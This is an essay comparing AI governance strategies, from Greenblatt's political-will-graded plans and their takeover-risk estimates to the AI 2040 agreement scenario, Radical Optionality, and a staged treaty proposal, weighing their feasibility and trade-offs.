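Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much political will they need, so he doesn't have to assume a single level. Plan A requires a strong international agreement with real enforcement. Plan D is for conditions roughly like today's, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. He tentatively put the risk of AI takeover at about 7 percent under Plan A and 45 percent under Plan D, though he has since estimated a smaller difference.

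On his original figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A cuts the total risk by 0.38 percentage points. If Plan D has a 50 percent chance of happening, technical work that lowers its risk from 45 to 44 percent cuts the total by 0.5 points. A campaign for an agreement would have to raise the chance of one by about 1.3 percentage points to match that. A funder most needs to know whether any campaign could do so, which can't be learned from sorting the plans.

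In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Greenblatt has worked with, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of such an agreement in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, but "plausible enough to aim for." According to Timewell's summary, its authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and a full-speed race 25 to 50 percent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, later that month and report 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Lawfare notes that he had already changed his estimate, which may explain the difference.

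Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own analysis gives the agreement, even if adopted, about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combining that with the 3 to 15 percent chance of adoption leaves roughly a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the agreement and it survives its first decade intact.

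Dave Friedman's main objection is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that the scenario assumes a wise American president, although the project tried to make China's decisions believable. The objection is fair if readers take the scenario as evidence that a deal is likely. It is weaker against a plan for what to do if a president is willing to make one. The plan would still look much worse if alarming incidents kept happening without making either government more interested in a deal.

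Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The United States could act before China agrees, which should make the first step easier. The case for going first would be much weaker if Chinese developers turned out to need little help from American research.

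*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments put off heavy rules altogether and prepare to regulate. These preparations would include reporting and transparency duties, audits, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, and legal definitions that an agency can update. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money on this, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. They are much more careful about costs to innovation. They say the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

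They believe that an international treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in America or Europe, and that transparency laws are more realistic because California and New York have already passed them. They also think such a treaty would be bad policy, so they oppose it for more than its low chance of passing. The federal part of their own program is less certain to be adopted than the state laws suggest. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, officials abandoned even its reporting rule, which was a very light form of regulation.

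Winter and Bullock say their approach would be insufficient if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. Strict regulation could then become necessary, and they think it might also become politically inevitable. Their approach relies on a prepared government having enough time to act between a clear warning and the worst harm. Scher and colleagues doubt there will be enough time. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Meanwhile, more chips spread to more places. Winter and Bullock worry more about regulating too early, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and early rules are hard to undo.

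The two sides could still support some of the same bills this year. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between governments. Winter and Bullock invite people who want stricter rules to back their program while continuing to argue for more. A group that accepts the invitation has to decide whether to mention the treaty when it lobbies for a transparency bill. Mentioning the treaty may lose the bill some votes, but if the group leaves it out, legislators may pass the bill without hearing why the group thinks they will need a treaty.
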